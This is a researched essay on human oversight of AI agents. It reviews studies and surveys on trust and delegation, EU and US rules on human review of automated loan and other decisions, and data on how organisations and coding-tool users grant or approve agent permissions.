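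Students were also unhappy when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they thought it had done the job well. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*. It differs from doubt about accuracy, so a better agent would not necessarily remove it. For example, a loan officer might agree with every word of a refusal letter and still object that the agent sent it before she had read it.

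Only one of the five tasks involved sending anything, so the study cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of an outsider seeing the result. The researchers also did not vary whether the agent asked for approval. The study therefore shows strong demand among students for the agent to ask for approval, but not how much more they would delegate if it did.

*DoubleAgents* (2025), a study of a system for scheduling and email, suggests that human oversight might make people more willing to delegate. Over repeated use, users worked out with the agent what they could safely hand over. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with delegating planning rose from roughly 5 to around 6.5, and their comfort with having it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to almost 6.8. But the study compared the same people before and after, so it cannot show whether comfort rose because they stayed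 involved or because they got used to the system. An agent that never consulted them might also have made them more comfortable, as long as it made few mistakes.

### High trust does not end the checking

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) tested whether people who trust an AI system stop asking for oversight, as they would if oversight were only a remedy for distrust. The participants were 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano, most of them computer science students. Each watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events. They then saw an answer that the researchers presented as coming from an AI system, and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4.

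Finally, participants said how they would want a similar video summarised. They chose to use the AI and check its output in 58.7% of the 392 trials, to refuse its help in 29.1% and to delegate fully in 12.2%.

| Trust rating | Refuse AI help | Use AI and verify | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 88 | 84 | 3 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 |

Chiatti and colleagues count ratings of 3 and 4 as high trust, and report that people kept control in 79.3% of those trials. That figure includes 26 trials in which people refused the AI's help. Excluding those trials, people who trusted the AI chose to verify its work about two thirds of the time.

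In the last two rows, people delegated fully in 12% of trials with a trust rating of 3 and 42% of those with a rating of 4. Much of the checking at "high" trust therefore came from people who still had some doubts, but even at the maximum rating, more than half wanted to verify.

Individual participants were also willing to delegate more when their trust was higher. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose a more trusting option were about 15 times higher. For someone who would otherwise have had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance would be about 62%.

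Willingness to delegate also rose during the session, while trust did not. After the researchers adjusted for trust, the odds of choosing a more trusting option rose by about 22% with each video. Participants may have become comfortable with the AI, or tired. If people delegate more as they tire, a bank's officers could check the agent's work less in the afternoon even if they trust it no more than they did in the morning.

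This study probably overstated the share of people who would choose to verify, because checking took participants no time. They only said what they would do with a future video, whereas an officer with sixty files would have to find time to check. The stakes were also low, since a mistake about which household chore came first would not matter to anyone. People would presumably check more if mistakes had serious consequences.

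In one part of the study, 28 participants also received an editable diagram of the people, objects and actions that the AI's answer relied on. They were more inclined to delegate than those who saw only text, which is consistent with the findings on adjustable forecasts and on explanations. But the estimate is very uncertain, and the researchers did not assign people to the versions purely at random. The diagram also did not reliably bring people's delegation closer to their trust.

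### Can better performance replace oversight?

The officers in Lushenko's experiment would apparently have given up some control for more precision. If the effects in the table add up, moving from moderate to maximum precision (+0.11) slightly more than offsets moving from shared control to full autonomy (-0.09). One officer asked for more than 95% accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable.

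The American public seems much less willing to give up human involvement for greater accuracy. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March phone survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 3% would rely solely on an AI for medical scans, even if it were proven more accurate than a human, while 81% wanted an AI and a human together.

Education made little difference to how often people chose the AI alone. College graduates chose a human and AI together more often than other adults (87% against 78%), but only because fewer of them wanted a human alone. No more than 5% of any group the pollsters reported, by party, sex, age, education or income, chose the AI alone.

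Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interprets the result as a lack of trust in AI. That is plausible, since only 21% of the same respondents thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. Many may not have believed the premise they were asked to assume.

But someone who fully believed that the AI was more accurate than a human working alone could also have chosen the combination, because the question gave no information about how accurate the two would be together. If they miss different tumours, a patient might reasonably expect the two together to catch more than either would alone. So the poll does not establish that people would give up accuracy to keep a human involved. To find out, a pollster would have to tell people that the AI is more accurate alone than with a human checking it, and then ask again. Anyone who still wanted the human would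 have to value something other than accuracy, such as having a person to explain the result or take responsibility for it.

Other American surveys suggest that people view medical AI more favorably when a clinician uses it. Only 17% of respondents trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems, according to Medical Economics (2026), but they were more optimistic about technology that helps clinicians detect cancer. The two questions also ask about different tasks, so the clinician's involvement may not explain all of the difference. Patients also benefit from a second reader without doing any extra work, whereas radiologists have to make time to check the AI.

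### Trust in the agent or in the arrangement

Most of this evidence suggests that oversight raises trust in the combination of an AI system and its safeguards, but not necessarily in the system itself. Lushenko's respondents rated technology, human control and regulation together, so a higher rating for a supervised system does not show that they thought better of the AI. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who could adjust the estimates were more confident in the forecasts they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41). The effect was similar whether the estimates came from the model or from another person, which suggests that participants were partly confident in their own judgment.

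The best evidence that control can build trust in the AI itself comes from a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 818 people. In a first round of ten forecasts, some people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged and others could adjust them. Everyone then saw how accurate their submitted forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more. Among those who could adjust the forecasts in the first round, 30% now chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who could not. They also rated the model more highly relative to themselves than the other group did.

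Being able to adjust the model seems to have made some people willing to give up that control. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation. People who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they could not learn how hard the task was and may have overrated their own ability. Even among those who had been able to adjust the model, 70% did not want to use it alone.

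A similar test for agents would have professionals approve an agent's decisions for several months, then offer to remove the approval step. If most accepted, they would have come to trust the agent itself rather than the arrangement. None of these experiments did that with important decisions. Until one does, the safer conclusion is that oversight makes people more willing to delegate mainly because they trust the arrangement, and that only a minority come to trust the AI enough to delegate without oversight. If a bank's loan officers accept an agent on the condition that they sign each loan, the bank would need to ask them again before removing that condition.

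## What do professionals want from regulation, and does it change their trust?

Most people want governments to regulate AI, and the few surveys of professionals suggest that they do too. There is much less evidence that regulation makes anyone more willing to trust AI. EU law will require human oversight of AI that helps decide who gets a loan starting in December 2027, so nobody has yet had to work under those rules.

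### Who wants AI regulated

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% believed regulation was needed, according to the press release printed in The New Times. The release calls this a "public mandate" for regulation.

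The 70% overstates the demand for new rules. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 43% in the same survey thought current regulations were adequate. Anyone who wanted more regulation than their country already had must be among the other 57%, which also includes people who were unsure. If everyone answered both questions, at least 13% thought both that AI needs regulation and that the existing rules were enough.

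These respondents were members of the public, though many use AI at work. The release also reports that 66% relied on AI's output without evaluating its accuracy and that 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. Some people may want regulation so that someone else will have checked the AI for them. Only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so for many employees a law might be the first rule about AI they have to follow.

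In a Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 US adults, more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a human in medical, court, school and benefits matters, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). Support crossed party lines and included people with the most positive views of AI, so distrust of AI can't be the only reason for it.

That right is modest, because a clerk who could explain why the benefits office had refused a claim, but not change the decision, would satisfy it. Americans evidently want more, since fewer than one in ten in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision on a loan or a job unsupervised. The respondents in the Johns Hopkins poll were also people who would use the right, rather than the doctors and teachers who would have to make themselves available.

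MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* is unusual in putting the same statements to professionals and the public. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, surveyed 2,050 members of the public with the polling firm Harris, and 200 technology experts separately. Both groups supported government regulation, so familiarity with the technology doesn't seem to turn people against regulating it. But they were responding to a statement that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection", which is hard to disagree with and mentions no drawbacks. The experts were also unusually engaged: they worked in technology, attended conferences and belonged to professional associations. Because there were only 200 of them, sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way.

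Professionals who are asked about their own work tend to want clear rules on who is responsible for an AI's mistakes, which is narrower than wanting AI regulation in general. The physicians in the American Medical Association's survey ranked clear liability rules highest among seven regulatory actions, and nearly all the legal teams in another survey said they would use AI more if accountability for errors were clearer. In most polls, a law on labelling AI-generated images would also count as AI regulation, but it would not address this concern.

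### What employees say would earn their trust

The Melbourne researchers asked employees more directly in an earlier study of over 17,000 people in 17 countries. They collected the data just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so hardly any respondents could have had today's agents in mind. *A survey of over 17,000 people indicates only half of us*, by Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, reports that 48% of employees were wary of trusting AI at work. Managers were more trusting than other employees.

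Even then, most employees preferred some AI involvement in management decisions, such as whom to hire or promote, to none. The most popular arrangements gave a human manager either 75% or 50% of the say and the AI the rest.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked people how important various principles and practices were to their trust in AI. These included monitoring a system's accuracy, a code of conduct, an independent ethics review board and adherence to international standards. On average, 97% considered each one important. The researchers describe these principles and practices as a blueprint for securing trust.

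Almost everyone considers an ethics board important, including people who already trust AI and people who never will, so this result can't explain why their trust differs. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing. A more informative question would make them choose, for example, between a certified agent that gets 95% of cases right and an uncertified one that gets 97% right. A loan officer who chose the first would show that she valued certification more than two percentage points of accuracy.

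### How rules could raise trust

Regulation might raise trust by enforcing a minimum standard of quality. Most loan officers can't test an AI agent themselves, just as most patients can't evaluate a drug trial. If a regulator keeps the worst agents off the market, an officer can reasonably expect any agent her bank buys to meet that standard. This only works if the regulator enforces the standard and it covers what she uses the agent for.

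**Settled liability** changes the consequences of a mistake for the officer but not the number of mistakes. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that an AI system can't be liable for anything because it has no legal personhood. Assigning a person to oversee it means someone can be held legally accountable. This may reassure the applicant, but that person could be the officer. She should be more willing to delegate if the bank is liable for the agent's errors, and less willing if she is liable, for the reasons Elish gave in describing the moral crumple zone.

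A **route of appeal** raises professionals' trust in the overall decision process more than in the agent, because it makes some bad decisions reversible without making the agent any better. A wrongly refused applicant has another chance, and the officer who signs off on the decision knows that hers isn't the last check.

Independent certification could help people who have no other way to judge quality. In the EU, a high-risk system that follows the official technical standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, lists the kinds of system that outside certifiers can apply to assess and includes "Agentic AI" among the technologies. However, the list covers only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and AI in regulated products. A company that builds a credit agent will assess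 its own agent, so the Act won't provide the independent certificate a loan officer might want.

### Is there evidence that it works?

The best experimental evidence on professionals is still Lushenko's study of senior military officers, whose trust rose by about a third of a point on a five-point scale when they read that international oversight existed. But they weren't told what the oversight involved or whether anyone enforced it, and they were judging weapons and intelligence systems.

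The other evidence is weaker. People in the 17-country study who said they would trust AI more with monitoring or review boards in place were predicting their own reactions. Lushenko's finding about officers who supported congressional approval is only a correlation, and officers interested in the technology may be more likely both to trust it and to have views on how Congress should handle it.

Comparisons between countries don't suggest that regulation has a large effect on trust either. The 17-country study included Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and the Netherlands, where people had been legally entitled to challenge certain fully automated decisions for more than four years. Yet people in Western countries were among the least trusting of AI at work, while those in Brazil, China, India and South Africa were more trusting. This is only a correlation across very different societies,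 and Gillespie and colleagues attribute part of the gap to beliefs about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Trust in Europe might have been even lower without the law, but the law evidently did not produce high trust by itself.

One reason may be that few people know which rules protect them. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that about half of respondents in the 2025 study did not feel they understood AI, or when or how it is used. Someone who doesn't know that an AI system assessed her loan application has no reason to think about her rights in that decision. Professionals probably know more about the rules in their own field, so regulation could affect their trust more than the public's. These surveys did not test that.

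A bank could test whether accepting liability changes how much its loan officers delegate. It could give them all the same agent, tell a random half in writing that the bank accepts liability for the agent's errors, and count how many files each group delegates. Researchers could also use the EU's timetable to study regulation on a larger scale. Rules for AI in lending and hiring will apply eight months before those for AI in medical devices, so researchers could survey loan officers and radiologists now and in the spring of 2028. If trust rose only among the loan officers, the rules would be a plausible explanation.

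### The case against: cost and false reassurance

Some critics think that regulation mainly adds cost. The European Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act will cost an extra €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). A large bank that spread the higher figure over 10,000 loans would pay about €4 a loan, much less than the €40 it costs to have our loan officer check one file. A small lender making 200 loans would pay about €200 a loan. Costs like these could keep small firms from using agents, even if the rules made their staff more willing to use them. The estimates were made before anyone had to comply, and the true cost could be well outside that range.

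*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that this year's amendments only postponed the problem. In the preamble to the amending regulation, EU lawmakers concede that late technical standards and late preparations by national governments made compliance more burdensome than expected. But that is a criticism of how the EU introduced the rules, and it would lose much of its force once the standards exist.

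False reassurance is a more serious objection where trust is concerned. If a rule makes people trust an AI system more without improving the system or its supervision, their trust becomes less well calibrated. Baldini warns in *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making* that untrained or unsupported overseers may give a false sense of security without reducing discrimination. This is a preliminary finding from a doctoral project that reviews other people's research, so it does not measure how common the risk is.

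Whether the risk materialises depends partly on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the loan officer has completed training and that her screen has a stop button. In a study, researchers could add twenty wrong recommendations to her queue and count how many she catches. A bank whose officer signs everything unread could pass the checklist but would fail the study. People who can't check for themselves are the most likely to be misled, and they also have the most to gain from a reliable certificate.

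Corrêa and colleagues accept that human overseers may rely too heavily on the AI, lack time or know too little to challenge it. They still think oversight seems preferable as an extra safeguard against errors, at least from a regulator's point of view. They also describe arguments that oversight keeps someone accountable and leaves room for empathy, since an official may learn about circumstances that a rigid standard would ignore. These are reasons to involve a human even if that person catches few errors, but they don't justify telling the public that the human will catch the AI's mistakes.

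### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and its Article 22 already covers many automated loan decisions.

The bank must first ask whether it based the decision *solely* on automated processing. If the loan officer studied the file and could have decided otherwise, the decision was not solely automated and Article 22 generally does not apply, but it probably does if she signs whatever the agent recommends. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice has also ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so Article 22 can apply to the score, at least where the lender draws strongly on it.

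The next question is whether the decision has legal effects for the applicant or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused loan normally does, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

If the answer to both questions is yes, the bank may automate the decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has given explicit consent. Further restrictions apply to the use of sensitive data, such as health data.

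A bank that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This form of oversight is an appeal by the person affected, so nobody has to look at the refusal until the applicant asks. Baldini notes that the article gives little detail on what the human must then do.

This protection may change, because the European Commission has proposed turning Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change. A bank could then treat automation as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. The governments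 agreed their position on the whole package on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The package was then due to be negotiated with the Parliament and the Commission, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing article applies until they agree on a final text and it takes effect.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

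The GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, while the AI Act places duties on the companies that build and use AI systems. The Act's oversight rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess whether individuals are creditworthy.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the agent. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both.

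The person overseeing the system must be able to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

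Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each decision. The Act requires that only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. A bank could therefore comply by having a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and can stop it. Customers who hear that the law guarantees human oversight may well imagine stronger oversight than this.

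Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The bank must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law counts as having met the general duty to monitor the system, and it keeps the logs as part of the records that financial law requires.

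Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee. An officer with two hundred files to sign could argue that she lacks the "necessary support", but the Act lets the bank organise its own resources. Corrêa and colleagues similarly criticise the Act for not saying how organisations should arrange oversight or how long a person should have to do it. The Act sets no minimum time for each file, which is the rule most likely to make the officer's signature meaningful.

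### When the EU's oversight rules apply

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to credit, hiring and similar uses from August 2, 2026. The amending regulation, adopted in July, postponed this to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The law firm Cooley advises companies to keep preparing, because other parts of the Act already apply.

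The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission asked for them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, since updated). The first standard, published in October 2026, covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. The others are still in development, so for now providers have no official standard for most of the requirements.

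Even after the new date, the rules may not apply to many agents, because a system already on the market or in use before then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank installs its loan agent in early 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to it. Public authorities must make their high-risk systems comply by August 2, 2030, even if their designs have not changed.

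The exemption is hard to apply to AI agents because their developers often replace the underlying models. A new model could change which applicants the agent refuses, even if every screen and procedure at the bank stays the same. That seems like a significant change in design, but a bank that wanted to avoid the rules might argue that it isn't.

The amendments also weaken a duty that already applies. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. Article 26 will still require proper training for the people who oversee high-risk systems, but until it applies, the loan officer has a weaker claim to training than she had a year ago.

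### State rules and professional duties in the United States

American states have often regulated one kind of decision at a time. California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, requires health insurers to have a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, rather than AI, make any decision to deny or delay care on grounds of medical necessity. Illinois's HB 3773, in effect since January 2026, requires employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. It also bans them from using AI in ways that discriminate, but does not require a person to review the decision.

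California also has regulations on automated decisions under its privacy law, which businesses must comply with by January 1, 2027. They cover significant decisions, including lending, in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who signs files without reading them would not meet that test. But the state's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal privacy law for financial institutions, so the regulations may not apply to most of the data in a bank's loan files.

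Lawyers and doctors have their own duties when they use AI, whatever their employers decide. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advises that lawyers must verify AI output, how thoroughly depending on the tool and the task, and may not leave work that calls for professional judgement entirely to AI. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules on which most states base their binding rules. Since September 2025, SB 1188 in Texas has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates and to tell patients they are using it.

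Professional duties to check AI work make delegation less attractive, because checking takes time and the professional remains responsible. They also give professionals some protection against pressure to skip the checks. A lawyer whose firm tells her to file AI-drafted briefs unread can reply that she could lose her licence. A loan officer usually has no comparable licence, so a manager can much more easily dismiss her objection to signing files unread.

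### Where the law leaves the loan officer

This table applies the two European laws to three ways the bank could use its agent when an individual asks for a loan.

| How the bank decides | GDPR Article 22, now | AI Act Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 for new or significantly changed systems |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends, and the officer studies the file and decides | Generally does not apply, unless the bank draws strongly on an automated score | Apply, because the agent assesses creditworthiness |
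| The agent recommends, and the officer signs without reading | Probably applies, because her review is only a token one | Apply, and the bank may be in breach if she lacks training, authority or support |
| The agent refuses or approves the loan alone | Applies, so the bank needs one of the three grounds | Apply, but a person only has to be able to monitor, override and stop the agent |

In the second case, the officer's signature may do little to help the bank under Article 22, yet her name is still on the decision. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the AI Act does not directly regulate liability, so whether the bank could blame her for a bad loan depends on national law, her contract and the bank's own policy. If she is reluctant to delegate because she expects to take the blame, the bank could address that by promising in writing to accept liability for the agent's errors, without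 waiting for December 2027.

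## How much authority do organisations give agents in practice?

Companies, including banks, can give agents authority without waiting for a law, and many already have. Most of these companies let agents act but require a person to approve at least some actions. In the most detailed records of how people handle these requests, which come from coding tools, users approve almost everything an agent asks to do, and many tell it to stop asking.

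### What leaders say

Lichtenberg (2025) reports in Fortune that only 6% of companies fully trusted AI agents to run their core business processes autonomously. The figure comes from a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. Another 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or non-core processes. As with Workday's survey, the sponsors, Amazon Web Services and the automation software company Workato, sell the technology being studied.

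The 6% counts only companies that fully trust agents with core processes, so the others may still give agents some authority. For example, a bank that let an agent approve loans up to €5,000 alone but had officers sign larger ones would not be among the 6%, even though lending is a core process and the agent had real authority over it. More companies had fully deployed agentic AI (9%) than fully trusted it with core processes. Only 12% said their risk and governance controls were fully in place, and companies without those controls have a sensible reason to withhold full trust even from a good agent. The leaders were also judging agents that are now well over a year old.

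In newer surveys, leaders expect to give agents much more autonomy than they think they can manage today. Meyers reports that in Deloitte's August 2026 survey of 501 US business and IT leaders, 61% expected most of their organisation's agents to be largely autonomous within four years, with people mainly overseeing them. But 70% said their organisations could not yet adequately trust and govern agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% held both views.

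IT managers are similarly torn. Riverbed, which sells IT monitoring software, found that 90% of IT managers and technology leaders wanted agents to power autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% said their organisation did not want AI to make operational decisions without human approval (Kobie, 2026, *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*). At least two thirds must therefore have given both answers. Either they use "autonomous" loosely, or they expect their organisations to relax the approval requirement within two years.

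### Why executives trust AI more than their staff do

Leaders in the August 2026 Charter survey were about twice as likely as other employees to trust AI over their own judgement. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives, 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) did so. The survey included only 503 executives, so the two-point difference between executives and managers could easily be chance, but the gap between either group and individual contributors is far too large to be.

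Charter's gap may arise because the person who chooses the agent isn't the one blamed for its mistakes. The executive who buys a loan agent will rarely have to explain a particular bad loan, but the officer who signed it will. There is some evidence that responsibility makes people more cautious. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who accepted less AI autonomy in work where they were responsible for the outcome. That survey compared tasks rather than ranks, so it supports the explanation but doesn't show that blame causes the gap.

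Job security may also matter. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, points out that executives have little reason to fear being replaced by an AI chief executive. In WORKBank, workers who feared for their jobs were slightly less keen on automation, which fits this explanation but suggests the effect is small.

Neither explanation accounts well for the managers. They trusted AI as much as executives did, even though a branch manager can lose her job to automation and be blamed for a bad loan.

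Familiarity is a somewhat better explanation for the gap. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports on a survey by Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, in which half of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 37% of all respondents. But 52% of software architects also did, so frequent use does not depend only on rank. Everyone in Charter's survey already used AI at work, so familiarity could explain the gap only if executives and managers used it more often or differently. As in the polls of workers, it is also unclear whether use leads to trust or trust leads to use.

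Elliott's other explanation is that AI is very good at executive summaries but less reliable on the specific problems that individual contributors usually face. If so, both groups could be judging AI accurately on the tasks they give it. Riverbed's survey offers some indirect support, since the respondents with technical skills were the most pessimistic about autonomous AI. A better test would be to give executives and staff the same tasks and see whether the gap remained.

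These answers are about trusting AI's judgement, not about giving an agent authority. As Peck notes, Charter did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice in important decisions.

### What companies let agents do

Stack Overflow surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology professionals in spring 2026. Use of agents at work had risen to 59% from 31% a year earlier, but 63% said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention. 60% said technical controls blocked agents from making unapproved system changes.

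The *2026 AI Engineering Survey*, by Notion, Amplify Partners and Vercel, which collected 1,053 responses, asked more precisely what agents may do. Among teams using agents, 90% let them write data, which means changing records as well as reading them. According to Meyers, 65% of these teams allowed this only with a human in the loop, and 25% gave agents full autonomy. At a bank, an agent that can write data could record a loan refusal as well as look up the applicant's debts.

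A quarter is a surprisingly large share, but the figure does not show which data these teams' agents could change. Full autonomy to write data could mean adding labels to a test database or editing customers' account balances. People who build AI products are also more likely than most to know how to limit the damage an agent can do.

Companies can also limit an agent's authority by keeping its tasks short. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) describes research led by Melissa Pan on more than 300 teams with agents in real use. In that research, 68% of agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in. The teams' main difficulty was reliability, which they handled by building simpler agents. Today's agents can often work through far longer tasks than those of 2025.

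Two surveys of large companies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. For the first, PYMNTS surveyed 60 senior technology executives in May at US wholesale, retail and construction firms with at least $1 billion in revenue. *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. No firm fully allowed an agent to act alone. Only 5% of retailers let agents carry out any action, even with human approval, which is a single company if the 60 executives were split evenly between the three industries.

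Vanson Bourne, a research firm, surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. More than half said their teams' AI could either follow set rules without anyone routinely checking it or complete entire processes without human approval, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey counted. Vanson Bourne asked about five kinds of AI, including predictive analytics and robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed steps such as copying figures from one form to another. Nobody expected a person to approve each of those steps. This can't explain all of the difference, because the highest figure, 59%, was for conversational AI and virtual agents. But a chatbot that tells customers when the bank opens also follows set rules, so even that figure may include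 very little authority over anything important.

The results may also depend on who answered, because employees can let agents act even when their company forbids it. PYMNTS surveyed senior technology executives, who are likely to know the official policy. Vanson Bourne's respondents described what they believed their own teams were running, and 32% of them thought people were using AI in ways their compliance staff would not approve.

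Vanson Bourne also found that 37% thought AI had made it unclear who is responsible for a decision. This is a problem even at a company that requires approvals. If a loan officer believes the credit department has checked the agent's reasoning, and the credit department believes she has, the loan may be decided without either of them checking.

### Approving what they cannot examine

A company can require human approval without giving the approver much information. Dayanand's *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports on a Harris Poll of 800 senior data executives, conducted for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. Of those executives, 72% would approve critical decisions by agents even if they could not review the reasoning, and 86% relied on agents for daily business workflows.

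Only 11% of the same executives thought autonomous agents were ready for sensitive areas such as hiring and regulatory compliance, and 5% said they could fully trace their agents' decisions. Without full tracing, a bank might be unable to find out why its agent refused a loan if the applicant appealed.

Dayanand gives 72% both as the share of executives who would approve critical decisions without seeing the reasoning and as the share who do not insist on explainability. These are different measures, since an executive might not demand an explanation for every forecast of office supplies but refuse to approve a dismissal without one. The answers also describe what executives would do, not how many critical decisions they have approved this way.

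The poll also complicates the argument that expecting blame makes people careful. Dayanand reports that chief data officers receive 46% of the credit when AI succeeds and 56% of the blame when it fails. If expecting blame reliably made them careful, few would be willing to approve decisions they can't examine. They may feel pressure to deploy agents quickly, or they may see no alternative. Some novices in Ma and colleagues' study delegated without much trust because they saw no alternative.

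### What the usage records show

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, but AI developers can see what users do. Anthropic published two sets of usage records in 2026. Both include Claude Code, its coding agent, which used to ask for permission by default before actions such as running a command.

Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People evidently push back when they have something substantial to judge. A request to run one command may be hard to evaluate without knowing what comes next, whereas a plan sets out the whole task.

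Users could read every request and still approve 97% of them, because most are for routine, safe commands. Anthropic considers the rate high enough to suggest that many people approve requests by reflex, but it had an interest in that conclusion because it was replacing the requests with an automated check. The approval rate also doesn't show whether people notice the dangerous requests among the routine ones.

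Many users had already set the agent to ask for permission less often. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Nearly all of these users had at least one rule broad enough to allow effectively any command. For example, a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent do almost anything on the computer.

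Developers' own accounts broadly match these records. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. One interviewee said that careful checking defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

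About 62% of these practitioners would still never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a machine. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. They seem to decide in advance which kinds of action are too dangerous, then pay less attention to the rest. This is a reasonable way to divide limited attention, as long as the dangerous actions are easy to recognise.

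### The person matters more than the task

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found little sign that companies match an agent's authority to the importance of the task. If they did, autonomy should vary mainly between tasks. The developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% of developers chose 4 or 5, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning.

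That order is sensible, but the kind of work explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained about 28%. The other 70% included cases where developers were unusually strict or relaxed about particular kinds of work. So who is using the agent is a much better guide to its autonomy than whether the task is testing or security. If the same were true at a bank, two officers with the same agent and the same files could give it very different authority, whatever the bank's policy was.

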